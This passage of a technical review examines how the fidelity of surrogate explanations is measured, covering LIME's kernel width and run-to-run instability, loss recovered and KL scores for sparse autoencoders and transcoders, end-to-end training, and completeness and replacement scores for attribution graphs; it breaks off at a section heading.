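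With many features, these weights barely favour samples near the input. For example, if there are 100 independent features, each scaled to a variance of 1, and the input is average on all of them, the squared distance to a random sample is about 100, give or take 14. The default width is 7.5, so most weights fall between 0.13 and 0.22. LIME would be fitting almost the whole dataset about equally, and a high weighted R² would be weak evidence about the network's behaviour near the input.

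The width of the test neighbourhood can also change which method looks better. In 2018 tests by Plumb and colleagues on a support vector model, MAPLE had lower error than LIME on seven of eight datasets when the neighbourhood had a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.25, LIME was significantly better on the three datasets with the most features, and MAPLE was significantly better on four of the others. They consider 0.25 too wide for a local explanation in high dimensions, but that depends on the use, since someone planning a large change to an input needs a surrogate that stays accurate over a large distance.

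*Regional Explanations* (2026) argues that there is no definite way to choose the kernel width in practice, because nobody knows the features' true local importance. One common approach is to compromise. The LIME variant OptiLIME picks the width that best balances fidelity against the stability of the explanation, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). The choice matters most near a decision boundary. In a synthetic example from *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), LIME's coefficients for two points near a boundary differed significantly between a narrow and a wide kernel, while those for a point well inside one class stayed the same.

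The way LIME represents the inputs can matter even more. By default, its software sorts each continuous feature into bins and fits the surrogate to whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) applied this to a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. Going from four bins per feature to five moved every coefficient close to zero for the same model and input. This is probably because the middle bin is then centred on zero, so for an input in that bin, a feature's average value is the same inside the bin as outside it. The weighted R² should at least reveal this failure, because a surrogate with no active coefficients is a constant.

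### Different explanations from repeated runs

LIME alters inputs at random, so running it twice on the same input gives different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to this noise, but later measurements are mixed.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, with 5,000 altered inputs per explanation and five repeats. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats than KernelSHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the prediction, but the two methods were not given equal amounts of computation. The order of the features was much more stable than the size of the coefficients.

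Patel also replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before it reached the forest. LIME's coefficients changed, although in four of six conditions the age coefficient changed no more than it varied between repeats. The weighted R² stayed almost constant throughout. It measures how well each surrogate fits, and surrogates with different coefficients can fit equally well, so a stable R² is not evidence that the explanation is stable.

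For images, LIME's result depends on what replaces the hidden patches. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran each method ten times on 100 images and measured how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard LIME scored 0.889, and two variants that fill the hidden patches with realistic image content scored 0.852 and 0.723. A high score doesn't imply fidelity, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary ranking would score 1.

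### Why good local fits don't add up to a global one

Researchers often average local scores over a test set. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy systems, reports LIME's fidelity as the average of its R² over all test cases. This is a reasonable summary of how well LIME's surrogates usually fit, but it is easy to mistake for the fidelity of a single model. The two quantities are

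$$\text{average local error}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\left[(g_x(x')-f(x'))^2\right]$$

$$\text{global error}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(g(x)-f(x))^2\right]$$

The first uses a different surrogate *g*<sub>*x*</sub> for every input, and the second uses one surrogate for all of them.

In the *x*² example, the tangent at any point has an error of 0.00002 within 0.1 of that point, so the average local error is 0.00002 over any set of inputs. The best single line for inputs between −1 and 3 has an error of 1.42, about 71,000 times larger. The tangents at −1 and 3 have slopes of −2 and 6, so someone who studied only one of them would get even the direction of the effect wrong at the other point.

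*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested what happens when people apply a local explanation to other cases. It used LIME's explanations of positive predictions as rules for predicting the model's answers on a test set. The false positive rates were 19.8% and 15.7% on two credit datasets and 3.3% on a loan dataset.

A collection of local surrogates can work as a global one if a rule determines which surrogate to use on each input. *ExplainReduce* (2025) reduces many local models to a small set that covers the data. It scores each input with the model assigned to it, and separately tests each local model on its input's nearest neighbours. The second test matters because the first checks each model only at its own input.

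### Why a good global fit can fail at the boundary

Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate matches the network perfectly on every input, but a surrogate with high average fidelity can still match poorly near a particular input.

Suppose applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The network approves everyone above 50, and the surrogate approves everyone above 52. The two agree on 98% of applicants, but on only half of those with scores between 48 and 52. The surrogate is wrong for every applicant who scores 51. A small change could alter the decision for applicants near the cut-off, so they have the most use for an accurate explanation.

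Laugel and colleagues found a similar pattern in LIME's own surrogates. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then measured how well LIME's surrogates for three of the points matched the forest within circles of increasing radius. The match was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones. The three surrogates had similar slopes even though the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. They followed the overall shape of the boundary, whereas a local surrogate should follow the part near its own point.

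### When a local match is enough

The case for local surrogates is that many questions concern one decision. A surrogate that explains why one person's loan application was rejected doesn't need to work for every applicant, so a poor global fidelity score is irrelevant. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues that a linear model would struggle to match a complex network everywhere but can match it closely in the right region without becoming harder to read.

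A user study in the 2019 paper by Plumb and colleagues gives this some support. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price by a set amount, changing one feature at a time and getting a new local explanation after each change. They needed an average of 11.45 steps with an ordinary network and 8.00 with one trained so that linear surrogates would fit it well locally. The study compared two networks, so part of the difference may be because the second network's predictions were easier to control. Still, many participants who preferred the second network said the price changed as the explanation predicted.

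A surrogate fitted to a narrow neighbourhood can nevertheless fail to explain a single decision. In the loan example, the network rejects an applicant with a score of 40, along with everyone else who scores between 35 and 45. A constant surrogate matches the network perfectly in that range, but it gives the score a coefficient of zero even though the decision depends only on the score. The 2018 paper by Plumb and colleagues describes this as a general weakness of local explanations near sudden steps in a network's output.

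To explain why the network rejected this applicant, the surrogate has to cover the point where the decision would change. Laugel and colleagues therefore find the nearest input that gets a different answer and sample around that input instead. They compared this with LIME by measuring how well each surrogate separated the network's two answers near the original input, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
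|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On every dataset except the crescents, tuning the kernel width helped much less than moving the samples. The paper gives two different radii for the test neighbourhood, 5% and 20% of the distance to the farthest data point, so it's unclear how local these scores are.

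## Loss recovered when part of a network is replaced

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder imitates one part of a network over all inputs, whereas LIME's surrogate imitates the whole network over a small range of inputs. Because a sparse autoencoder or transcoder outputs internal activations, its output can't be compared directly with the network's final output. Researchers therefore substitute it for the part it imitates and run the rest of the network as usual. Deleting that part would increase the network's loss, and the usual metric, loss recovered, is the fraction of this increase that the surrogate prevents.

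### Three runs on the same text

The score uses the cross-entropy loss from three runs: the original network, the network with the surrogate spliced in, and the network with the part deleted. To delete a part, researchers usually set its output to zero, which they call zero ablation. Then

$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{deleted}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

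Suppose the original network has a loss of 3.0 nats, which rises to 3.3 when the surrogate replaces part of the network and to 12.0 when that part's output is set to zero. The surrogate adds 0.3 nats and zeroing the part adds 9.0, so the surrogate recovers 1 − 0.3/9.0 = 96.7% of the loss. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, and a surrogate that always outputs zeros would score 0%.

Researchers at Redwood Research used a score of this kind in 2022 for causal scrubbing, a method of testing hypotheses about how a network works. The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. The researchers reported how much of the network's performance remained as a percentage of loss recovered. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this kind of score to sparse autoencoders in 2023. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*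 (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) credits the metric to Bricken and colleagues and gives the formula above with zero ablation as the baseline. The paper uses the metric to compare two autoencoder designs at the same number of active features.

### How the baseline changes the score

Setting activations to zero can produce internal states far from any that occurred in training. A milder form of deletion replaces the activations with their average over many texts. If this gives a loss of 5.0 instead of 12.0, the surrogate in the example recovers 1 − 0.3/2.0 = 85% of the loss, even though its predictions have not changed.

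Switching baselines can't change the ranking of surrogates for the same part of the same network on the same text, because the one with the lower spliced loss always scores higher. Across different parts, the ranking can reverse. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The last column below follows from the other two:

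| Layer | Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Implied damage from deletion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 98.7% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 98.3% | 4.4 |
| 15 | 0.389 | 94.5% | 7.1 |

The layer 1 autoencoder adds more loss than the layer 2 one but has a higher score, because deleting layer 1's activations increases the loss more than deleting layer 2's. The layer 15 autoencoder adds about five times as much loss as the layer 2 one, yet its score is less than four points lower.

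These autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Setting the residual stream to zero removes everything the network has computed up to that point, whereas setting one MLP's output to zero removes only that block's contribution. Almost any reconstruction therefore looks good compared with a zeroed residual stream.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected to the score for this reason. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation, but splicing it in raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

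### Converting loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues prefer the second figure, which doesn't depend on a deleted network. It requires a series of models of the same design, trained with increasing amounts of compute. A curve fitted to their losses gives the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced network's loss. The score is that compute divided by the original network's training compute. OpenAI had such a series because it had trained smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup.

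Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.16 nats (an invented figure), and deletion adds 9 nats, as in the earlier example. A surrogate that recovers 98.2% of the loss then adds 0.16 nats, which is equivalent to training with a tenth of the compute. A surrogate that recovers 96.7% adds 0.3 nats, which is equivalent to training with about 1.3% of the compute. The two scores differ by 1.5 percentage points, but the equivalent compute differs by a factor of about 7.5.

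Few researchers outside large labs have a suitable series of models for the conversion. It also has the weaknesses of average loss, because it is based on it. GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, but the two could make mistakes on entirely different tokens.

### How researchers report loss now

Many researchers now report the increase in loss directly. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calls this the primary evaluation metric for sparse autoencoders. It doesn't require a baseline with part of the network deleted, and a reader can compare two surrogates of the same network by subtracting one increase from the other. Zeng and colleagues still use zero ablation, reporting both the change in loss and the share recovered relative to that baseline. Neither paper converts the loss into compute.

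SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders (Karvonen et al., 2025), measures several aspects of fidelity separately. Its core metrics, as listed in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026), are a KL divergence score and a cross-entropy loss score, which compare the network's outputs, and explained variance, mean squared error and cosine similarity, which compare its activations.

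### Changes that cancel in the average

Loss recovered is also open to the problem that Dutta and colleagues pointed out in average loss, where increases at some positions can cancel decreases at others. Suppose the original network gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 at two positions. With the surrogate spliced in, the probability rises to 0.8 at one position and falls to 0.2 at the other:

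| | Change in loss (nats) | KL (nats) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 becomes 0.8 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 becomes 0.2 | +0.69 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3 |

Loss recovered is 100%, even though the surrogate has moved 30% of the probability on average. The KL figures assume that the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, and any reshuffling among them would raise KL further without affecting the loss. The average KL is 0.24 nats, whereas Helcig and colleagues found that noisy copies kept their accuracy when KL was below about 0.01 nats.

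KL can't cancel in this way because it is never negative. A normalized KL score puts it on the same scale as loss recovered:

$$\text{KL score}=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{spliced})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{deleted})}$$

The original's KL from itself is zero, so the formula for the KL score needs only two divergences. Apart from sampling noise, the KL score equals the loss recovered on text sampled from the original network, because KL is the expected increase in loss on that text. The two scores can differ on text written by people, which the original predicts imperfectly. A surrogate that happens to predict this text better than the original does can recover more than 100% of the loss, but its KL score can't exceed 100%.

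Normalizing also makes the score depend on the baseline again. The two-token example scores 97.3% if the baseline is deleting the part, which causes a KL of 9 nats, but 87.8% if the baseline is mean activation, which causes a KL of 2 nats. The raw KL is 0.24 nats in both cases and is a clearer warning than either percentage.

### A surrogate with a lower loss than the original

Zeng and colleagues found a real case in which loss and KL move in opposite directions. Most autoencoders cover one fixed layer, but their ScopeSAE can cover a different layer for each token, choosing between layers 3 and 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It scores each layer by multiplying the activations by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which estimates how much that log-probability would fall if the activations were set to zero. ScopeSAE then reconstructs the activations at the layer with the highest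 normalized score and writes the reconstruction back there.

With 64 active features per token, splicing ScopeSAE in lowered the model's loss by 0.20 nats. No autoencoder they compared it with had this effect:

| Surrogate | Change in loss (nats) | Loss recovered | KL as published | KL divided by 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 103% | 495 | 0.97 |
| ScopeSAE after training on KL | +0.07 | 99% | 98 | 0.19 |
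| TopK autoencoder at layer 11 | +0.10 | Below 100% | 109 | 0.21 |
| RouteSAE, which learns which layer to use | +0.11 | Below 100% | 83 | 0.16 |

The published KL values are too large to be nats per token. An average of 495 would require the spliced model to assign probabilities of around *e*<sup>−495</sup> to tokens that are likely under the original. The training setup probably explains why the values are so large. When Zeng and colleagues trained on KL, they used a PyTorch setting that sums the divergence and divides by the batch size, and their texts were 512 tokens long. If the batch was a set of whole texts and they evaluated KL the same way, the published values are totals per text, and the last column gives approximate nats per token.

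On this reading, the surrogate with the best loss is about 0.97 nats from the original, more than four times as far as the TopK autoencoder. Zeng and colleagues see this as a benefit. They say the autoencoder discards parts of the activations that have little to do with the prediction, which shifts probability towards the correct token and so necessarily away from the original's predictions. They conclude that the high KL reflects sharper predictions rather than a poor reconstruction.

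A surrogate is supposed to reproduce the original's behaviour, including its uncertainty, though someone who wants a better language model may reasonably welcome a lower loss. ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.438 nats where the original's first choice was right and raised it by 0.144 nats where that choice was wrong. The model apparently became more confident in its first choices, and the average loss improved because, by these figures, about 59% of them were right. When Zeng and colleagues trained the autoencoder's decoder to match the original's outputs, KL fell by 80% and the improvement in loss disappeared.

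Sharpening towards the correct token also doesn't have to produce this much KL. Raising that token's probability from 0.4 to 0.49 lowers the loss by 0.20 nats with a KL of only 0.016. Uneven changes produce more, but even the jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in the earlier example gives a KL of only 0.38. If the estimate of 0.97 nats is right, the surrogate probably changes the predictions much more than the improvement in loss requires.

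ScopeSAE uses the correct token to choose a layer, but this doesn't explain the reduction in loss. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the model's own top prediction instead, the loss still fell by 0.206 nats.

Zeng and colleagues' surrogates might lower the loss because the original models started out weak. Their published losses put the unmodified Llama model at about 3.98 nats on web text. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019, has a loss of 3.14 nats on a similar collection in Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The two models divide text into different tokens, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but one would expect the newer model to do better. If something in the setup was already impairing the Llama model, a surrogate would have more room to lower the loss. The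 largest improvement Zeng and colleagues report, 1.15 nats for Qwen2.5-0.5B, is large enough to deserve the same check.

### Variance unexplained and its effect on the output

Sparse autoencoders usually train on their reconstruction error, without running the rest of the network. To make this error comparable across layers, researchers divide it by the variance of the activations. For activations *x* with mean *x̄* and a reconstruction *x̂*, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

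$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always outputting the mean scores 1. Explained variance, in SAEBench's list, is usually one minus this fraction.

FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that direction. Suppose the activations have a variance of 99 in a direction that later layers don't use, and a variance of 1 in another that determines the answer. An autoencoder that keeps only the first direction has an FVU of 1% but loses the information needed for the answer, while one that keeps only the second has an FVU of 99% and leaves the output unchanged.

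Real autoencoders are less extreme, but they can still score much better on loss recovered than on FVU. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders from the total number of features and the number active at once. For 16 million features with between 32 and 256 active, it predicts an FVU of roughly 20% to 30%. An autoencoder of that size recovered 98.2% of the loss, although its training may have ended before its error fell to the predicted level. Even with unlimited features, the formula predicts an FVU of 17% to 20% for the same range of active features.

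When Gao and colleagues varied only the number of features in one type of autoencoder, reconstruction error predicted both KL and the increase in loss through a simple power law. The relationship differed between types of autoencoder, and it no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. FVU is therefore more reliable for comparing sizes of one design than for comparing different designs.

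### Whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful

An autoencoder is a better surrogate if the information it loses is mostly information the network doesn't need. Wes Gurnee tested whether this was the case for GPT-2 small in 2024. He replaced activations with their reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the originals, and compared the effects on the next-token probabilities. The reconstructions changed the predictions much more, which suggested that autoencoders were losing the information the network needed. Gurnee called these errors pathological.

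Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argue in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random points were too easy a comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, including many that real activations hardly use. An autoencoder's errors are more likely to lie in directions that the network uses.

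They therefore tried two more realistic kinds of error. One was the difference between two real activations from other texts, scaled to the size of the autoencoder's error. The other was the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They avoided an earlier baseline that moved the original activation towards a different one, because this also subtracts part of the original. That subtraction has a large effect of its own, which makes the comparison unfair.

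Over about 2 million tokens, they reproduced Gurnee's result for the evenly spread errors. Most of the gap disappeared when they compared the autoencoders with the realistic errors instead. At layer 6, the autoencoders' average KL was nearly the same as that of these artificial errors, but the comparison varied considerably between layers.

This makes "pathological" too strong a word for the autoencoder's errors at layer 6. They are still about as harmful as an arbitrary realistic disturbance of the same size, whereas a surrogate that kept the most important information would make less harmful errors.

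### Training a surrogate on the network's output

Braun and colleagues changed the training target to address this problem. In their method, called end-to-end training, they spliced the autoencoder into GPT-2 small, froze the network's weights, and trained the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the spliced network's. A penalty on active features kept the autoencoder sparse, as in ordinary training.

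At the same number of active features, the end-to-end autoencoders caused less than 45% of the increase in loss that the standard ones did. Braun and colleagues also compared three autoencoders with similar losses:

| Training target | Active features per token | Increase in loss (nats) | Match with the original's later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 69.4 | 0.145 | Closest overall |
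| Match the output | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much worse |
| Match the output and the later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | Close to the standard autoencoder |

The autoencoder in the second row needs fewer than half as many features for the same loss. But the activations it produces in later layers are much less like the original's, so the network may be computing similar predictions in a different way. Autoencoders trained this way from different random starts also learned quite different features, so many sets of features can produce nearly the same output. A researcher who used one set to explain the original network could be describing a computation that only happens with the surrogate in place.

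Adding the later activations to the training target (third row) corrected most of the mismatch and made the features consistent across random initializations. Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

Braun and colleagues considered the objection that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to optimise for that directly. That is a fair defence of the training method, but their results show that a low KL is weaker evidence of an autoencoder's internal match with the network if the autoencoder was trained on KL. Comparing later activations provides a separate check, as long as the autoencoder wasn't trained to match those too.

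Lee and Heimersheim's results are consistent with this. The errors of end-to-end autoencoders were large, but they had little effect on the output up to a length of about 50, after which KL rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. End-to-end training therefore moved the errors into directions that have little effect on the output. Yet adding a single feature from an autoencoder trained only on the output changed the predictions less than adding one from a standard autoencoder, which is surprising if end-to-end training is supposed to find the features that matter most.

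### A short fine-tune and mixed results

Karvonen found that training end-to-end only at the end of a run gives most of the improvement in loss. He trains an autoencoder on reconstruction error as usual, then adds a KL term for the last 25 million tokens, out of 500 million in the main experiments. The KL is often hundreds of times smaller or larger than the reconstruction error, depending on the model and layer, so he rescales it on every batch to give the two terms equal weight.

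This cut the increase in loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features per token and took about half the time. It did worse at 20, where the autoencoder hadn't finished adapting. Much of the original error seems to have been simple, since a very restricted adjustment to the autoencoder's weights captured more than half the gain. (This was a rank-2 adapter, which can change a weight matrix only by adding a matrix of rank two.)

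The lower loss did not make the features consistently more useful. Karvonen tested them on SAEBench, which includes several tasks that depend on individual features. In RAVEL, researchers try to change one fact in the model, such as a city's country, without changing related facts. In spurious correlation removal, they delete features to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. In targeted probe perturbation, they delete the features for one concept and check whether a classifier for that concept gets worse.

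| Autoencoder | Improved after fine-tuning | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, which uses a penalty to limit active features | RAVEL, sparse probing | Spurious correlation removal |
| TopK, which fixes the number of active features | Spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | RAVEL, unlearning |

The changes for TopK were smaller and less consistent. Autoencoders trained end to end from the start did notably worse than standard ones on RAVEL and several other tasks, even though their losses were similar to those of the fine-tuned autoencoders.

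Karvonen suggests that the benchmark may give higher scores to features that people can easily separate, while the network's own representations are more entangled. If so, an end-to-end autoencoder could be more faithful and still score lower. Braun and colleagues found a poor match with later activations, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for autoencoders trained only on KL. Karvonen's autoencoders were also trained on reconstruction error, so the two results don't settle the question.

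Individual features can also fail without much effect on the overall scores. Gupte and colleagues, who study whether autoencoders still work after the network is pruned, point out that a core score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of features behave incorrectly, if the others compensate. The 5% illustrates a limit of averages and is not a measured failure rate, but this limit is why they test feature-level behaviour separately. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They treat accurate reconstruction, recovery of the right features and preservation of behaviour as three separate results.

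They cite an experiment with artificial data that illustrates the difference. The researchers generated the data from known features, so they could check whether an autoencoder found those features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Allowing more active features normally makes reconstruction easier, so a better reconstruction score would have been a poor guide to whether the features were right.

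### Separating an edit from the reconstruction error

Researchers often edit a feature while the autoencoder is spliced in, to see what that feature does. The autoencoder's own error can distort the result if they compare it with the original network's output. Suppose the original network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80. Splicing in the autoencoder lowers this to 0.70, and switching off a feature for France lowers it to 0.50. Of the total drop of 30 percentage points, 10 come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error and 20 from switching off the feature.

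Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to remove this confound. The researcher calculates how the edit changes the autoencoder's output and adds only that change to the original activations:

$$x_{\text{edited}}=x+(\hat x_{\text{edited}}-\hat x)$$

With no edit, the term in brackets is zero and the network behaves exactly as before, so any effect must come from the edit. The edited activations may still be unlike any the network produces by itself.

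Researchers who trace which features contribute to an answer often represent the reconstruction error as an extra component, called the error node. This keeps the error in the computation but doesn't explain it. Karvonen notes that the error node is often among the most important contributors. When it is, part of what determines the answer lies outside the features that researchers can read, even if loss recovered is close to 100%.

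## Replacing many layers at once

A surrogate at a single layer introduces error at only one point, and the original network's later layers process the result. A replacement model has a surrogate at every layer, so each one after the first receives activations that earlier surrogates have already altered. Small errors at each layer can add up to a different answer from the original network's.

### How errors compound

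Each layer of a language model adds its MLP's output to the residual stream. Leaving out attention, the original network computes *x*<sub>ℓ+1</sub> = *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> + *m*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*<sub>ℓ</sub>), where *m*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the MLP at layer ℓ. Suppose every MLP gives way to a per-layer transcoder *m̂*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which imitates one MLP and writes only to its own layer. If *x̂*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the altered residual stream and *e*<sub>ℓ</sub> = *x̂*<sub>ℓ</sub> − *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the error so far, then

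$$e_{\ell+1}=e_\ell+\left[m_\ell(\hat x_\ell)-m_\ell(x_\ell)\right]+\left[\hat m_\ell(\hat x_\ell)-m_\ell(\hat x_\ell)\right]$$

The first bracket is how far the existing error would change the original MLP's output. The second is the transcoder's own error on the altered input. Transcoders train on activations from the original network, so their errors are likely to be larger on altered inputs than in training.

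Suppose each transcoder adds an error of size 1 and each layer enlarges the error it inherits by 10%. If all the errors point in the same direction, the total after 17 layers is about 41, compared with 17 without that enlargement. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, and without enlargement they would total only about 4. Attention can increase the error further, because altered activations can change which earlier tokens the network uses.

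### Matching half of the top tokens

In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. The largest had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. They ran it as a full replacement model, which computes attention as usual but takes every MLP output from the transcoder. Its top predicted token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. This match rate rose with the number of features and was higher than for per-layer transcoders.

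The prompts were random pieces of text like those used in pretraining, but the researchers kept only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit makes the test harder by removing positions where the original's first choice is so far ahead that even a large error would not change it. Requiring a correct prediction probably makes the test easier, since Dutta and colleagues found that models have smaller margins when they are wrong.

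Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%, because ordinary text contains many tokens that are easy to predict. Suppose the original is at least 80% confident at 40% of positions, and the replacement model agrees with it at 95% of those and 50% of the rest. Overall agreement would then be 68%. (These figures are invented, apart from the 50%, which might not hold where the original is wrong.)

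The filter also keeps only prompts that the original model answers correctly, so every changed decision is a new mistake. The full replacement model is right on only half of these prompts, so someone who used it to explain one of the original's answers would often be explaining a different answer.

### A replacement model for one prompt

To avoid this problem, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study:

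1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and its normalization denominators, the numbers it divides activations by to control their scale.
2. At each layer, record the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it.
3. Build a model that uses the transcoder features, keeps the attention patterns and denominators fixed, and adds the recorded differences back in as constants.

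The outputs now match exactly, however poor the transcoder is. Freezing attention and normalization also makes the direct effects between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph to trace an answer back to the prompt.

A match on one prompt doesn't show that the two models compute the answer the same way or guarantee a useful explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that activates on text following "(b)", which here was the correct option. The graph didn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the model used attention for that step and the graph takes attention patterns as given.

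### Replacement and completeness scores

Error terms could carry most of the computation in a local replacement model. *Circuit Tracing* measures their share with two scores calculated from the attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens.

First, take the absolute value of each contribution and divide by the total going into the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. These shares form a matrix *A*, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each contributing one. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Adding up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes gives the influence matrix

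$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

A node's influence on the answer is its entry in the output token's row. If several output tokens are likely, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Embeddings and error terms have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other, and their influences sum to 1. The replacement score is the embeddings' share of this total, which is the influence that runs from the prompt to the output either entirely through features or by a direct link.

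The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is node *t*'s influence on the answer (for an output token, its probability weight) and *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of its inputs that comes from error terms, then

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_t w_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where the sums run over features and output tokens.

Suppose the only path from the prompt to the answer passes through two features, and error terms supply 10% of the input to each feature and to the output. Completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73. With five features, the replacement score would fall to 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and completeness would still be 0.90. The replacement score therefore falls as the chain gets longer, while completeness reflects how well the individual steps are explained.

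For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Surrogate, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures come from a single prompt, but cross-layer transcoders also scored better on average over the evaluation prompts.

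The per-layer transcoders score only two points lower than the cross-layer transcoder on completeness but 24 points lower on replacement score, and path length could explain nearly all of the larger gap. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.80<sup>2.3</sup> ≈ 0.60 and 0.78<sup>3.7</sup> ≈ 0.40, close to the published replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. This check is rough because it combines figures from two prompts.

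A shorter path is easier to read, but it may not match how the original network computes the answer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and these features and the ones for Denmark reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in layer 1 that write directly to many later layers. If the original network builds up the answer through mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer transcoder omits part of the mechanism despite its higher replacement score.

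The graphs people read are also much smaller than the ones used to compute these scores. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes and counts the rest as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. A score from the full graph would overstate how much of the computation a reader can follow in the pruned graph.

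### Scores from an open-source version

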